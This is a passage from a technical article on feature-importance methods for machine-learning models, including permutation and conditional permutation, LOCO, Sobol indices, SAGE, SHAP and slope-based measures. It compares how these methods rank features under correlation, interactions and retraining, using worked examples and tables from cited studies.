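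A linear regression with products of pairs of features gave much clearer evidence of extrapolation. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots gave a score of about 220, more than twice the total variance of house values. The restricted score was 0.72. When Borgonovo and colleagues computed Shapley values for single predictions of this regression, it predicted a value of about minus a million dollars for some of the artificial records for one house. Yet it had the best test accuracy of their three models, explaining 92% of the variance. Test accuracy doesn't measure errors on artificial records, because the test records are real houses too.

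### Features that look relevant and aren't

A feature that is irrelevant to the target can have a positive permutation score even without any strange behaviour outside the data. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, derive this for linear models. With two features the argument is short. Suppose Y = X₁ plus noise, X₂ is irrelevant, both have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Training on a limited sample gives slightly wrong weights, w₁ and w₂. On a very large test set, the permutation importance of X₂ is then

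2·w₂·ρ·(1 − w₁).

With ρ = 0.9, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1, this comes to 0.018. The score is the same if the errors go the other way, giving weights of 1.1 and −0.1. Such compensating errors are typical of positively correlated features, because the data determine the sum of the two weights much better than their difference. More training records would shrink the score, but more test records only make it easier to show that it differs from zero. Conditional permutation gives exactly 0 in both cases.

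Chamma and colleagues call such results false positives, which is right if the question is whether X₂ adds information about the target. But the model gives X₂ a weight of 0.1, so a positive score correctly shows that the model uses X₂.

One experiment used deep networks with 300 records and 100 features in ten blocks, with correlations of up to 0.8 within each block. Five features determined the target. As the correlation rose, a significance test based on ordinary permutation flagged irrelevant features more often than its nominal rate of 5%, while a test based on conditional permutation stayed at that rate. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones, so the correlation mainly harmed the choice of cutoff between them.

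On UK Biobank data from 8,357 volunteers, conditional permutation rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation had found important for predicting age. Chamma and colleagues attribute the rejections to correlations between the measurements. Nobody knows which of the 16 are irrelevant to age given the other measurements.

An irrelevant feature can even outrank the relevant ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give an example with Y = X₁ + X₂ plus noise. The two real features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with three irrelevant features. In a random forest, the irrelevant features scored highest. A little arithmetic shows why: each irrelevant feature has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with the target, while each real one has only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A tree looking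 for a single good split will therefore often prefer an irrelevant feature. (The score in this example is impurity importance, which adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the error during training. Permutation can inherit the problem, because it scores the same trees.)

### What the remedies cost

A conditional permutation usually shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. Chamma and colleagues train a random forest to predict the feature from all the others, and subtract the prediction from each actual value to get a residual. They shuffle the residuals among the records, add them back to the predictions, and run the original network on the result. Suppose a man of 190 cm has a predicted weight of 88 kg. If he receives the residual of somebody 6 kg lighter than predicted, his weight becomes 82 kg, instead of the 45 kg he received from the ordinary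 shuffle in the first section.

Conditional shuffling works without retraining the network but requires a separate auxiliary model for each feature. Computation grows with the square of the number of features, because there are more models to train and each has more inputs. If an auxiliary model misses a strong relationship, the supposedly conditional shuffle still produces improbable records.

Shuffling residuals can also produce values outside a feature's observed range, as Borgonovo and colleagues show for two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95. Their restricted permutation converts each feature's ranks into values from a normal distribution, shuffles the residuals on that scale, and converts the results back, so every value stays within that range. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal after the conversion.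 That assumption fails if, for example, one feature is high when another is very high or very low. In the ten-feature simulation, restricted scores for the network and the linear regression nearly matched the conditional ground truth, while those for the forest varied more.

A related method replaces a feature with its knockoff, an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features but resembles the original as little as possible. Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, applied this method to Hooker and Mentch's simulation. With a linear model, X₁ and X₂ were ranked correctly when their correlation was below 0.5 and too low when it was above 0.5. They prove that when two normally distributed features have a correlation c above 0.5, each has a correlation of 2c − 1 with its own knockoff. At c = 0.9 this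 is 0.8, so replacing the feature changes little.

They call this a failure of the construction, which it is if the aim is to recover the coefficients. But exact conditional permutation also lowers the scores, and it starts to do so at weaker correlations. The next table compares the methods for a model that has correctly learned Y = X₁ + X₂, where the features are normally distributed with variance 1. The last column gives the score for shuffling both features together.

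| Correlation c | Ordinary permutation | Knockoff | Conditional permutation | LOCO | Joint permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7.96 |

The conditional score is 2(1 − c²) and LOCO is half of that. Hooker and Mentch prove that this relationship holds for linear models in general. To recover the size of the coefficient, they suggest dividing a score by the share of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, which here is 1 − c². This is exact only for linear models, and it is undefined when one feature duplicates another, because the score and the share are both zero.

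Retraining avoids artificial records, but it requires a new model for every feature. Hooker and Mentch also tested a variant that shuffles the column and then trains on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of inputs the same. On hourly bike rentals, a forest's ordinary permutation scores made temperature look important, but the variant with retraining ranked it quite low, probably because the dataset also records how warm it feels, which is nearly the same information. The low rank doesn't mean that temperature has little influence on rentals.

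Fröhlich and colleagues instead change the training by weighting the training records so that the feature under examination is uncorrelated with the others in the weighted data. Strong decorrelation leaves only a few records with much weight, which reduces predictive accuracy somewhat.

Grouping keeps the original model and needs no auxiliary ones. The analyst shuffles all the correlated columns together, so each record receives all their values from one other record. For k exact copies, the group scores 2 whatever the value of k, which undoes the dilution described at the start of this section. Impossible combinations can still arise between the group and the features outside it. The analyst also has to choose the groups, and the score doesn't show which member of a group the model uses. If two features have effects in the same direction but a strong negative correlation, the group can score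 less than either member alone. At c = −0.9, the joint score in the last table would be 0.4, while each feature alone would still score 2.

Liang and colleagues suggest keeping one feature from each cluster or combining the cluster into one feature. Simple averaging can also understate importance, because the average of two uncorrelated features has half the variance of either one. With the same coefficient, it therefore gets half the permutation importance of a single feature. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, the average of X₁ and X₂ ranked slightly too low when the correlation was below 0.5.

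### What conditional scores hide

When features are near copies of each other, conditional permutation and LOCO give them scores close to zero, however much the model depends on what they measure. In the last table, at a correlation of 0.99, each feature has a conditional score of 0.04, but shuffling both raises the error by almost 8. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge that two highly correlated features both get a conditional importance of zero, which they attribute to the definition of conditional importance. Their only workaround is to remove such cases before the analysis.

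Each score of zero means that a feature is dispensable while its copy remains. An analyst who simplifies the model by deleting every feature with a score of zero removes both copies. In the first example of this section, that raises the squared error from 0 to 1, the whole variance of the target.

Conditional scores also don't show how a model would respond if near copies stopped agreeing. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are readings from two thermometers that have always matched. The models (X₁ + X₂)/2 and 3X₁ − 2X₂ both have conditional scores of zero for both thermometers. If the first thermometer starts to read one degree too high, the first model's output is off by half a degree and the second's by three. Ordinary permutation importance does show this difference, with a score for that thermometer of 0.5 in the first model and 18 in the second. It is unreliable for most purposes because it uses impossible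 records, but those records are worth testing for an engineer who worries about a broken sensor.

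## How do the rankings compare with those of other global measures?

Analysts also rank features by a model's slopes, by the average size of its local explanations, and by the results of retraining it. These rankings often differ from those of permutation importance, Sobol indices and SAGE, and we can usually predict the direction of the difference from what each score measures. A feature can rank last on one score and first on another even when both are calculated correctly.

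### Steep but shallow

The slope of a model with respect to a feature, ∂f/∂Xᵢ, is the change in output per unit of change in that feature, for a very small change with the other features fixed. Positive and negative slopes would cancel in a plain average, so the derivative-based global sensitivity measure squares them first:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂Xᵢ)²].

In *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, Kucherenko and Song (2016) describe the derivative-based measure as a generalisation of an older screening method by Max Morris, which averages the effects of small finite steps. An algorithm that works backwards through the calculation, as backpropagation does in a neural network, finds the slopes for all features at once. This takes no more than about six times the computation of one model run, whereas the computation needed for Sobol indices grows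 with the number of features.

The two approaches can reverse a ranking. Suppose the target and the model are both

f = X₁ + 0.1·sin(50·X₂),

where X₁ and X₂ are independent and standard normal. The second term is a fast, shallow wave. It never moves the output by more than 0.1 in either direction, but its slope, 5·cos(50·X₂), is often much steeper than the slope of X₁, which is always 1. The square of the cosine averages ½, so the mean squared slope for X₂ is 25/2 = 12.5.

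| Score | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance due to the feature | 1 | 0.005 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0.01 |
| SAGE value | 1 | 0.005 |
| Mean squared slope | 1 | 12.5 |

The right order depends on the size of the input change that matters. A sensor that reads 0.01 too high moves the output by 0.01 if it measures X₁, and typically by 0.035 if it measures X₂. For any error larger than about 0.15, X₁ typically moves the output more. The variance-based scores therefore understate how sensitive the model is to small errors in X₂, and the slope score greatly overstates how far X₂ can move the output.

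The slope score still limits the total Sobol index. If the features are independent and Xᵢ is normal with variance σ², then

STᵢ ≤ σ²νᵢ / Var(f).

The proof uses the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function with small slopes can vary. For a normal variable Z with variance σ² and a smooth function g, Var(g(Z)) ≤ σ²E[g′(Z)²]. With every feature except Xᵢ fixed, the model is a function of Xᵢ alone, so the inequality applies to it. Averaging both sides over the other features gives E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)], the numerator of the total index, on the left and σ²νᵢ on the right. Dividing both sides by Var(f) gives the bound.

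For X₁ in the example, the upper bound and the index are both 0.995, because the inequality becomes an equality for a straight line. For X₂ the index is 0.005 but the bound is 12.4, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. Kucherenko and Song also give a lower bound for normal features, which replaces the mean squared slope with the square of the mean slope. This bound is again 0.995 for X₁, but it is practically zero for X₂ because the slopes of the rising and falling parts of the wave cancel.

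A mean squared slope near zero, measured on a suitable scale, therefore guarantees a small total index, which makes the slope score useful for screening out features. The slopes can still be large when the total index is small. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended the bound to many other distributions and tried it on an artificial function with 20 inputs, ten of which have almost no effect. The bound was at most 0.014 for each of those ten. It was much less informative for one influential input, at 7.98 when the total index was 0.165.

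The scale of the features matters because slopes depend on units. Lamboni and colleagues also examined a simple model of a river flooding over a dyke. The river's maximum flow rate had the highest total index, 0.353, but its mean squared slope was about a millionth, because one extra cubic metre per second is a tiny change in a flow that varies by hundreds. Dyke height and bank level had equal mean squared slopes, since the formula subtracts both from the water level, but their total indices were 0.276 and 0.036 because dyke height varies much more. When the researchers multiplied each mean squared slope by the constant for its input's distribution, the four inputs with the highest scores were also the four with the highest total indices. Standardising the features, as most people do before training a network, removes much of this problem.

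Sampled slopes can also miss an influential feature. Suppose a model outputs 1/(1 + e^(−1000·X)), which jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as a standard normal X passes zero. X determines the output completely, and its true mean squared slope is about 66. But the slope is negligible except within about 0.01 of the jump, where only 0.8% of records lie. A sample of 200 records has a 20% chance of containing none of them, and the estimated mean squared slope is then practically zero. With a true step, such as a decision tree's, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the inequality no longer applies. Shuffling X would show its importance in both cases.

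SmoothGrad, a popular method for neural networks, averages the slope over noisy copies of each record. In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowers the mean square of the averaged slopes for X₂ from 12.5 to 0.024. Doubling the noise lowers it to less than a billionth, far below the wave's small share of the variance. X₂ can therefore rank first or last, depending on how much noise the analyst chooses.

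*Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) starts with a score based on a feature's squared slopes, then adds half the absolute value of the average product of its slope with each other feature's slope. In a model of the spread of Ebola with eight parameters, this gave three parameters much larger shares than squared slopes alone did. Duan and Ökten attribute the difference to interactions, but the products can also be nonzero in a model without interactions. For f = X₁ + 0.1·X₂, squared slopes give scores of 1 and 0.01, while the new method gives 1.05 and 0.06, so the weak feature X₂ scores higher because the strong feature X₁ is also in the model.

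### The average size of an explanation

SHAP values use the Shapley rule to explain a single prediction. Here the value of a set of features is the model's average prediction when only those features are known, so the SHAP values for a record add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. With independent features, each feature's SHAP values average to zero over the population, so analysts report the mean absolute SHAP value as the global score.

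In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. For a standard normal feature, the average absolute difference is about 0.80, so a coefficient of β gives a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.80·|β|.

Mean absolute SHAP doesn't use the target, so it can rank a harmful feature first. In the earlier case, where Y = X₁ + X₂ but the model outputs X₁ + 3·X₂, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80 for X₁ and 2.39 for X₂, while the SAGE values are 1 and −3. X₂ has a high SHAP score because it moves the predictions a lot, but its SAGE value is negative because those movements make the predictions worse.

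Weak features look larger under mean absolute SHAP than under SAGE, because absolute values don't shrink small effects as squares do. If two features vary equally and one has a tenth of the other's coefficient, the weaker one scores a tenth as much under mean absolute SHAP and a hundredth as much under SAGE.

For rare features, averaging absolute values has the opposite effect. In the drug example, an allergy raises the reaction by 3 in one patient in a hundred. The allergy's SHAP value is 2.97 for an allergic patient and −0.03 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is 0.059. The dose's is 0.80, which is more than 13 times as large, while its SAGE value is 11 times the allergy's. Taking square roots of the SAGE values, to put them on the scale of the output, reduces that ratio to about three. Squaring gives extra weight to large effects, which partly makes up for their rarity.

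Local methods that measure contributions from zero, instead of from the average, can rank features differently. Koenen and Wright use an example in which the target includes X₁ + X₂, where X₁ has mean 0, X₂ has mean 2 and both have variance 1. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by its slope, gives X₂ an average contribution of about 2. The mean absolute contributions would be 2.02 for X₂ and 0.80 for X₁. Sobol indices, permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP would rank the two features equally, because they have the same coefficient and variance. Centring the data before training removes this difference.

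### Training again

LOCO, which retrains the model without a feature, ranks independent features in the same order as the total Sobol index and permutation importance if the original model is ideal. It isn't very useful for understanding a flawed model's behaviour, because the retrained model may not have the same flaw.

An analyst can also do the opposite of LOCO and train a model on each feature alone. For ideal predictors and squared error, the resulting reduction in error is the numerator of the first-order Sobol index, which is zero for X₂ in the model X₁ + X₂·X₃. Covert and colleagues point out that single-feature models underestimate the importance of features that work together, whereas LOCO underestimates the importance of features that duplicate each other.

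LOCO is also hard to use in practice with hundreds of features, because removing one hardly changes the loss, and chance differences between two training runs can easily be larger than the effect of the missing feature.

### Seven scores for the same features

The next table compares two features in each of four examples by dividing the second feature's score by the first's. A value above 1 usually means that the second feature ranks higher. In the third example, the target is X₁ + X₂, but the model's coefficient for X₂ is 3.

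| Score | X₂ and X₁ in X₁ + X₂·X₃ | X₂ and X₁ in the sine example | X₂ and X₁ with an exaggerated coefficient | Allergy and dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0.005 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Permutation importance | 1 | 0.005 | 3 | 0.09 |
| SAGE value | 0.5 | 0.005 | −3 | 0.09 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Model trained on the feature alone | 0 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Mean squared slope | 1 | 12.5 | 9 | 9 |
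| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.4 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.07 |

In the third example, LOCO scores both features −3 because each retrained model lacks the exaggerated coefficient and has a lower loss than the original.

The slope score ranks the allergy above the dose because it doesn't depend on how many patients have the allergy. It treats "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1 and uses the slope between them, which for this formula equals the real effect of 3. A neural network trained only on zeros and ones has no data between them, so its slope at either value may differ from the effect of changing "no" to "yes".

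### Tests on trained models

In 2020, Covert and colleagues tested whether importance scores predict how well a set of features performs. They drew 5,000 random subsets of the features for each of four datasets and 1,500 for the handwritten digits. They trained a new model on each subset, added up the scores of the subset's features, and correlated this total with the model's performance. They used a neural network for the digits, boosted decision trees for the bank, bike and credit data, and logistic regression for the breast cancer data.

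| Score | Bank marketing (16 features) | Bike rentals (12) | Credit quality (20) | Breast cancer (50) | Digits (784) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Model trained on the feature alone | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| LOCO | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

SAGE and permutation importance have the same correlation, to two decimal places, on every dataset. However, the test doesn't separate good scores from mediocre ones very well. If every feature scored one point, the total would count the features and still correlate with performance, because models with more features usually predict better. LOCO's negative correlation on the digits probably also comes from subset size. If its scores are mostly noise and average slightly below zero, the total falls as the subset grows. The test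 also retrains every model, so it measures the information in the features instead of how much one network depends on them.

The maps of scores for the digits differed much more than one would expect from these correlations. Replacing a pixel with its average value gave noisy scores, as permutation did. Covert and colleagues call the LOCO map meaningless, because removing any single pixel hardly affects the performance of a retrained network. The single-pixel models gave a plausible map, as SAGE did.

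A second test on the digits compared the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels from each method. Networks trained on the pixels that SAGE ranked highest were the most accurate. The single-pixel models were best at finding pixels with no predictive power, and SAGE also did well, but most of the other methods failed. A low score from those methods was therefore poor evidence that a pixel carried no information.

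Koenen and Wright tested local attribution methods on simulated data, where they knew which features mattered. The target was a sum of separate effects with no interactions, and the features were uncorrelated. In one test they trained 200 networks on 12 features and correlated each feature's attributions with its true contributions to the target. When slopes were used as attributions, the correlations for continuous features varied widely around zero. This is expected, because the slope of a linear effect is the same in every record while its contribution varies. Attributions based on Shapley values correlated strongly with the contributions, and these methods were generally the best at detecting weak and moderate effects.

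Slopes did better in another test, in which ten of 20 features affected the target. For each of 1,000 test records, Koenen and Wright took the ten features with the largest absolute attributions and computed the F1 score, which here is the share of those ten that affected the target. Random choice would give 0.5. Plain slopes had almost perfect average scores over 500 repetitions for linear effects and for categories, even when the network had little training data. For non-linear effects and large training sets, a version of DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks, did better.

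Slopes do well here partly because the test ranks features separately for each record. An important feature can get a contribution near zero when its value is close to the reference, even if its slope is large. Averaging absolute contributions over all records would remove much of this disadvantage. The test also treats features only as important or unimportant, so it doesn't show which method orders the important features best.

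Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, also used data for which the true formula is known. They generated data from 100 physics equations and trained models ranging from linear regression to neural networks. They applied each explanation method to both the trained model and the true equation, and measured how far the two explanations differed. Partial effects, which are based on slopes, and SHAP were the most robust. Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference record, was unstable only for models built from decision trees.

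This test shows whether a method gives similar explanations for the trained model and the true equation, but a method can be consistent and still miss an influential feature. The global partial effect of Aldeia and de França averages a feature's absolute slope while holding the other features at representative values. In X₁ + X₂·X₃, the slope for X₂ is X₃. If the representative value of X₃ is its mean, 0, X₂ scores zero even though its interaction with X₃ accounts for half the output variance. Their version of the Morris score also gives zero because it averages signed effects, so the positive and negative ones cancel. Averaging absolute slopes over the actual values of X₃ gives 0.80.

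The two 2025 studies used real data. Miao and Matveev compared the Sobol indices for their small diabetes network, described earlier, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Principal component analysis ranked glucose, body-mass index, insulin and blood pressure highest. The Sobol indices gave the same top four, except with age in place of blood pressure. Principal component analysis uses neither the network nor the diagnosis, so this overlap is only weak evidence that the Sobol ranking is right. Blood pressure and insulin strongly influenced the network's first hidden layer but had much less influence on its output. An analyst who scored the hidden layer would therefore overestimate how much blood pressure affects the prediction.

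Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, compared permutation importance with several combined local attributions and with a causal score of their own. They used small networks on three datasets: one simulated, one on the fuel consumption of cars, and COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants. For each method, they set the features it ranked low to zero, kept the others, and measured how much the output changed. A large change means that the method gave low ranks to features the network used. They added up the changes for different numbers of kept features:

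| Score (lower is better) | Simulated data | Fuel consumption | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal score, Shapley version | 1.9 | 2.52 | 5.17 |
| Permutation importance | 1.9 | 2.76 | 5.48 |
| Combined SHAP values | 1.9 | 2.78 | 8.51 |
| Combined SmoothGrad | 1.9 | 2.86 | 6.47 |
| Combined Gradient × Input | 1.9 | 3.00 | 18.29 |

Permutation importance did well on both real datasets, even though this test measures the network's output rather than its accuracy. The poor COMPAS result for Gradient × Input shows that a feature's low rank can depend heavily on the method. The test replaces features with zero, which is only one possible value, and changing several features at once can create unusual records. Most of the methods got identical results on the simulated data, so the test can't separate them there.

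On COMPAS the methods also disagreed about the most important feature. One version of the causal score ranked recidivism (repeat offending) first, and the other ranked it second. Most other methods gave it little importance and favoured the number of prior offences. When Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on each feature alone, the F1 scores were 0.897 for age, 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offences. The three features are almost equally informative on their own, so whether one ranks first or third matters less than it might seem.

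The causal score counts only the variation that a feature doesn't inherit from its causes among the other features. With independent features, it equals the Shapley effect. With dependent features, it can give most of the credit to a feature the model never uses. The model in the lung-capacity example outputs weight alone. If we assume that height helps cause weight, height accounts for 64% of the variation in weight, so the causal score gives height 0.64 and weight 0.36. That split is sensible for tracing differences between people back to their causes, but as a description of the model's formula, it understates the influence of weight.

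### Which features each score ranks low

| Measure | What it responds to | Features it tends to rank lower than other measures do |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | Output variance explained by the feature alone | Features that act through interactions |
| Total Sobol index | All output variance that involves the feature | Features with steep but small effects; rare features |
| Shapley effect | Output variance, with interactions shared equally | Members of large interactions |
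| Permutation importance | Rise in loss after shuffling | Features whose effects don't follow the target; individual copies of a feature |
| SAGE value | Reduction in loss, shared among the features | Features whose effects the model exaggerates or reverses |
| Mean squared slope | Response to very small changes | Features that act through a jump or narrow threshold; features measured in small units |
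| Mean absolute SHAP | Average size of the feature's contribution to a prediction | Rare features with large effects |
| LOCO | Information that the other features cannot replace | Features with close substitutes |
| Model trained on the feature alone | Information the feature carries by itself | Features that are useful only in combination |
| Causal score of Saha and colleagues | Variation that the feature doesn't inherit from other features | Features that mostly pass on the effects of earlier causes |

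## How much do training and sampling change the ranking?

An importance score is an estimate, so the ranking can change when the analyst retrains the network or repeats the calculation. The network may have missed a relationship, or learned it in one of several equally accurate ways. Even for a fixed network, the scores depend on a limited sample of records, shuffles and feature orders.

Whether a change in the ranking after retraining is an error depends on what the scores are meant to describe. Burk and colleagues distinguish between scores that describe one trained model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the true relationship in the population. A bank auditing its own network wants the scores to reflect that network's peculiarities, which would be errors to a biologist studying the population.

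### Relationships the network has not learned

Suppose the target is X₁ + X₂·X₃, where the features are independent and standard normal, but the network has learned only f = X₁. X₂ then has a permutation importance of 0 instead of 2, and a SAGE value of 0 instead of 0.5. These zeros are correct for the network but understate X₂'s influence on the target.

The network's excess risk, its risk above that of the ideal model, is 1, the variance of the missing product. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* shows that, apart from sampling error,

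LOCO's error = (excess risk of the model without the feature) − (excess risk of the full model).

Without X₂, the best predictor is X₁, so a retrained model that learns X₁ has no excess risk. LOCO's error is the retrained model's excess risk minus the original's, or 0 − 1 = −1, so X₂ scores 0 instead of 1. If both models missed some other relationship equally, the resulting excess risks would cancel. If the retrained model learned less well than the original, LOCO would be too high.

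The same reasoning applies to SAGE, which averages over the orders in which the features can be added. Only sets that contain both X₂ and X₃ have an excess risk of 1. X₂ is added after X₃ in half of the orders, so its SAGE value falls by 0.5.

Excess risk has three parts. Approximation error remains when no network of the chosen kind can represent the relationship. Estimation error comes from having limited training data, and optimisation error comes from the random starting weights and other randomness in training. Averaging several networks can reduce estimation and optimisation error, but not approximation error.

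### Equally accurate networks with different rankings

Statisticians call disagreement between equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. It can occur with duplicated features, as described in the section on correlation, but also with independent features.

Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, and two networks have each learned one effect fully and the other only by half:

| Model | Squared error | SAGE (X₁, X₂) | Permutation importance (X₁, X₂) |
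|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | 0.25 | 1, 0.75 | 2, 1 |
| Network B: 0.5·X₁ + X₂ | 0.25 | 0.75, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Average of the two networks' scores | | 0.875, 0.875 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Averaged model: 0.75·X₁ + 0.75·X₂ | 0.125 | 0.94, 0.94 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Ideal model: X₁ + X₂ | 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two networks rank the features in opposite orders. Averaging their scores removes the disagreement but leaves each SAGE value 0.125 too low. Averaging their predictions and scoring the resulting model halves that error. Both procedures give the same permutation importance.

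SAGE's value function, 2Cov(f_S, Y) − Var(f_S), subtracts the variance of f_S. Averaging the networks cancels some of their random variation, which makes this term smaller. With independent features, the averaged model's SAGE value is therefore never below the average of the individual networks' values.

For permutation importance, let f′ be the prediction after the shuffle. When the features are independent, f and f′ have the same mean square, so those terms cancel and leave

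PIⱼ = 2E[Y·f] − 2E[Y·f′].

The predictions are no longer squared, so the score of the networks' averaged prediction equals the average of their individual scores. With correlated features, this equality still holds under conditional permutation, which keeps the distribution of the records unchanged. It can fail under ordinary shuffling, which also makes the networks predict on unrealistic records.

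For LOCO with squared error, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* estimates how much averaging helps. If the outputs of any two of B models have a correlation of ρ, averaging the models multiplies the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B.

More varied models reduce the error more: ten models with a correlation of 0.5 leave 55% of it, while ten at 0.9 leave 91%. The formula covers only random errors, because its derivation assumes that the systematic errors of the models with and without the feature cancel.

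The averaged model is also a different function from the networks it averages. If two networks assign coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 to an irrelevant feature, the averaged model ignores it, although each network uses it. The averaged model's score of zero would mislead a bank that uses only one of the networks.

### Experiments with averaged models

The paper tested this on three artificial functions with 20 features and as much noise as signal. In the main comparison, each model was trained on resampled versions of 512 records, and the reference was the score obtained with 100,000 records. The networks had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 8 units.

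Over 100 repetitions, LOCO and SAGE scores were consistently closer to the reference when computed on the averaged model than when computed on each model separately and then averaged. Scores from the averaged model also separated relevant features from irrelevant ones better. Averaging the separate models' scores sometimes gave less variable results despite the larger error, so stable scores are not necessarily accurate. For permutation importance, averaging the models barely improved the scores, even though the averaged model predicted much better.

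These functions suit the method because networks trained on enough noise-free data explain almost all of the variance. Averaging cannot remove approximation error, but these networks have hardly any.

Another test used real gene measurements from 572 breast cancer patients. Ten genes had known links to the cancer's subtype, and the researchers shuffled the other 40 across patients to make them irrelevant. With ten networks, applying LOCO to the averaged model ranked the ten linked genes higher than averaging the networks' separate LOCO scores did.

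The largest experiment used blood samples from 46,382 people in the UK Biobank to predict body-mass index. The researchers kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations, then trained ten ensembles of boosted decision trees. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model.

LOCO identified leptin, a hormone that regulates energy balance, both when applied to the averaged model and when the researchers averaged the separate models' scores. Two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out only with the averaged model; with averaged scores, their error bars largely overlapped zero. Both proteins have known links to insulin and fat mass, so the higher scores are plausible, but nobody knows the true scores. The comparison may also favor the averaged model because the ten separate models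 had learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and tree depths from 5 to 30, so some were probably poor.

### What the error bars cover

SAGE's standard errors reflect random sampling but not retraining. If the network hasn't learned a relationship, more passes through the algorithm only give a more precise estimate of the same mistaken score. All the passes draw from the same dataset, so the standard error shrinks towards zero even if that dataset has only 200 records. Johnsen and colleagues also distinguish the convergence of the approximation from the uncertainty of the estimate.

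In an invented example of a network that predicts loan defaults, income has a SAGE value of 0.50 and age has 0.42, each with a standard error of 0.05 after 1,000 passes. The table gives 95% intervals, assuming the two errors are independent and the estimates don't change with more passes.

| Passes | Income | Age | Income minus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.52 | −0.06 to 0.22 |
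| 4,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

After 1,000 passes, the interval for the difference between the two features' importance includes zero, so their order is undetermined. After 4,000, that interval excludes zero, even though the features' separate intervals still overlap slightly. The interval for the difference is therefore a better test of the order than whether the separate intervals overlap.

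Now the analyst trains four more networks on the same data, from different starting weights, and runs enough passes to make the sampling error negligible:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.440 |
| Age | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.436 |
| Difference | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Income ranks first in the first network, and that ranking is correct for that network. But the average difference over all five networks has a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.09, so the ranking for the training procedure is undetermined, and more passes would not change that.

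Johnsen and colleagues estimate a different part of the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They keep the trained model fixed, repeatedly resample the test records with replacement, and recompute the scores. In the simulation described earlier, the more common of the two interacting counts had a 95% interval of −0.038 to 0.14. This covers almost all of the rare count's interval, so their order is undetermined, although both affect the outcome. They call the common count highly likely to be influential because its average is above zero, but this is a generous interpretation because the interval includes zero.

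The *xplainfi* package of Burk and colleagues offers a test that includes retraining. It splits the data repeatedly, trains a model on each split, and applies a t-test to the scores. The training sets overlap, so an ordinary t-test would give intervals that are too narrow. The package widens them with Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which adds the ratio of test to training records to the usual variance factor of 1/K for K splits. With 25 splits and 90% of the records used for training, the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.15, making the interval nearly twice as wide.

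| Source of uncertainty | SAGE's standard error | Bootstrap of the test records | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature orders or shuffles | Yes | Only if each repetition redraws them | Yes |
| Choice of test records | Only draws from the same dataset | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and starting weights | No | No | Approximately |
| Relationships that every trained model misses | No | No | No |

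The package can apply the corrected test to all its scores and warns users who run fewer than ten splits. However, the evidence for the test comes mainly from permutation importance, and Burk and colleagues note that nobody has specifically examined it for LOCO. They also offer tests that compare losses record by record on a single test set, including a LOCO test and the conditional predictive impact test, which can use the knockoffs described earlier.

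Testing many features also makes false positives likely. At a 5% significance level, 100 useless features produce five on average. For a study meant to confirm a finding, Burk and colleagues suggest limiting the chance of any false positive. In an exploratory study, limiting the expected share of false positives among the features declared important is often enough.

### Can an interval include the model's own error?

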